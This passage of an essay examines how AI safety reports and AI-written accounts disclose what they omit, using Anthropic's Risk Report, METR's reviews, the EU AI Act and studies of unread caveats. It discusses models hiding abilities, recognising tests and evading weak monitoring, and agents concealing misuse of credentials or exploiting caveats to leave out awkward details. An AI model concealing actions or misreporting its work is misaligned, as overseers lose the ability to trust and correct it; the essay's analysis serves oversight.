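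Laboratories' reports on their models often put the limits in a separate section. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment, meaning models acting on goals that their developers didn't intend. Two of them are that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that they may recognise more often than it thinks that they are being tested. These serious and specific limits begin on page 67, and the limits of Anthropic's internal monitoring come later, in an appendix. The executive summary starts on page 9, and an official who reads no further will learn of the limits that would affect a decision only if the summary includes them.

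METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety, also read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, though mainly because its models had limited capabilities. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

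The public could see that the report had gaps, but not whether the missing material supported or undermined its conclusions. Anthropic could have disclosed that without revealing the content, in a sentence such as "The examples we have removed would make our monitoring look weaker."

The review is a good model of disclosure. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they used only the internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They also let readers judge how independent the review was by stating that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of it, that it removed nothing, and that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

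METR's other reports from 2026 contain similar statements, but their contents differ widely. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. By contrast, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

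Such a notice can't replace the evidence, but it changes how much weight a careful reader puts on the conclusion. It can also reveal what the omission was meant to protect, a problem maps rarely have. METR explains that some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. An agent that works on confidential data could have the same problem, since a notice such as "omits three steps involving the merger" would already disclose too much.

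Even a short public sentence can lose important information. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of the same Risk Report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

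"Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it would be equally true of 1.2 and 1.97, and the public couldn't tell which was closer. Anthropic could have published a range instead of a limit in no more space. The uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

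Some evaluators want companies to publish the evidence itself instead of better statements about it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also let people evaluate the investigators, who are hard to judge when they publish only a verdict. Cotra accepts that some gaps will remain, citing an investigation in which METR described its methods but didn't publish the prompts it had used.

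Publishing the evidence works well for scientists with time to read it. A reviewer with ten minutes already has the evidence, a 300-step log, but needs someone to shorten it. Publishing and shortening can be combined if the short version links to the evidence and the disclosure covers how the two differ.

### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for what it calls high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires suppliers of these systems to give users instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

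Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That year, the EU's Council and Parliament negotiated a postponement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

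The requirements to be "concise" and "complete" conflict, much as legibility and preservation constraints do, and Article 13 doesn't specify how to balance them. Its instructions also describe the system in general. A bank might learn from them that an explanation method agrees with the model 85% of the time, but the loan officer looking at one refusal still wouldn't know whether its explanation was among the other 15%. Neither article explicitly requires disclosure of what a particular explanation left out, though a regulator could argue that overseers need this information to interpret an output correctly. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so for many overseers any disclosure will depend on company policy or on what they ask for.

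### Unread caveats and permission to mislead

The most obvious objection is that people don't read notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by inviting 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. Every student saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included giving up a first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this or didn't object to it.

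Those terms were long, and nearly everyone had learned from other websites that reading such terms changes nothing. Caveats on AI explanations can fail for the same reason. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 explanations hide a serious fault. If all 1,000 carry the notice "AI can make mistakes", the chance of a fault is still 5% after a reviewer reads it. If a more selective notice appears on only 100 explanations, including 40 of the 50 faulty ones, the chance of a fault is 40% when the notice appears and about 1% when it doesn't, so people have a reason to read it.

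The second figure is also risky, because reviewers may stop looking at accounts without a notice, and ten of the faults are in those accounts. Every account should therefore list what nobody has checked, even when there is no specific warning to give.

A more troubling objection is that disclosure may make the writer less honest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their advice averaged about $16. When they earned more for overestimates, it averaged about $20, and when they also had to disclose this incentive, it rose to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than without the disclosure. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have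 exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

An AI company could behave in the same way. Once every account includes the sentence "This summary omits some details", the company can more easily justify omitting an awkward detail. A model could also learn this habit if its developer rewarded highly rated reports and didn't penalize anything a caveat covered.

A detail that would change the overseer's decision belongs in the account, even if a notice says that some details are missing. A company that tests accounts against their logs can enforce this by ignoring general caveats when it scores the accounts. For example, an account that left out dropped records would get no credit for saying that it "omits some data preparation."

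It also helps if the writer of the account doesn't write the whole disclosure. In the specimen, software produces the counts, and a different person or program could list what nobody checked. An agent that wanted to hide its use of someone else's password would be unlikely to report that nobody had checked for this.

Companies that test their reviewers with planted errors could find out whether disclosure notices work by giving some reviewers the account alone and others the account with its notice. To test for the effect Cain and colleagues found, they would also have to compare accounts written before and after the notices were introduced, to see whether writers had started leaving out more.
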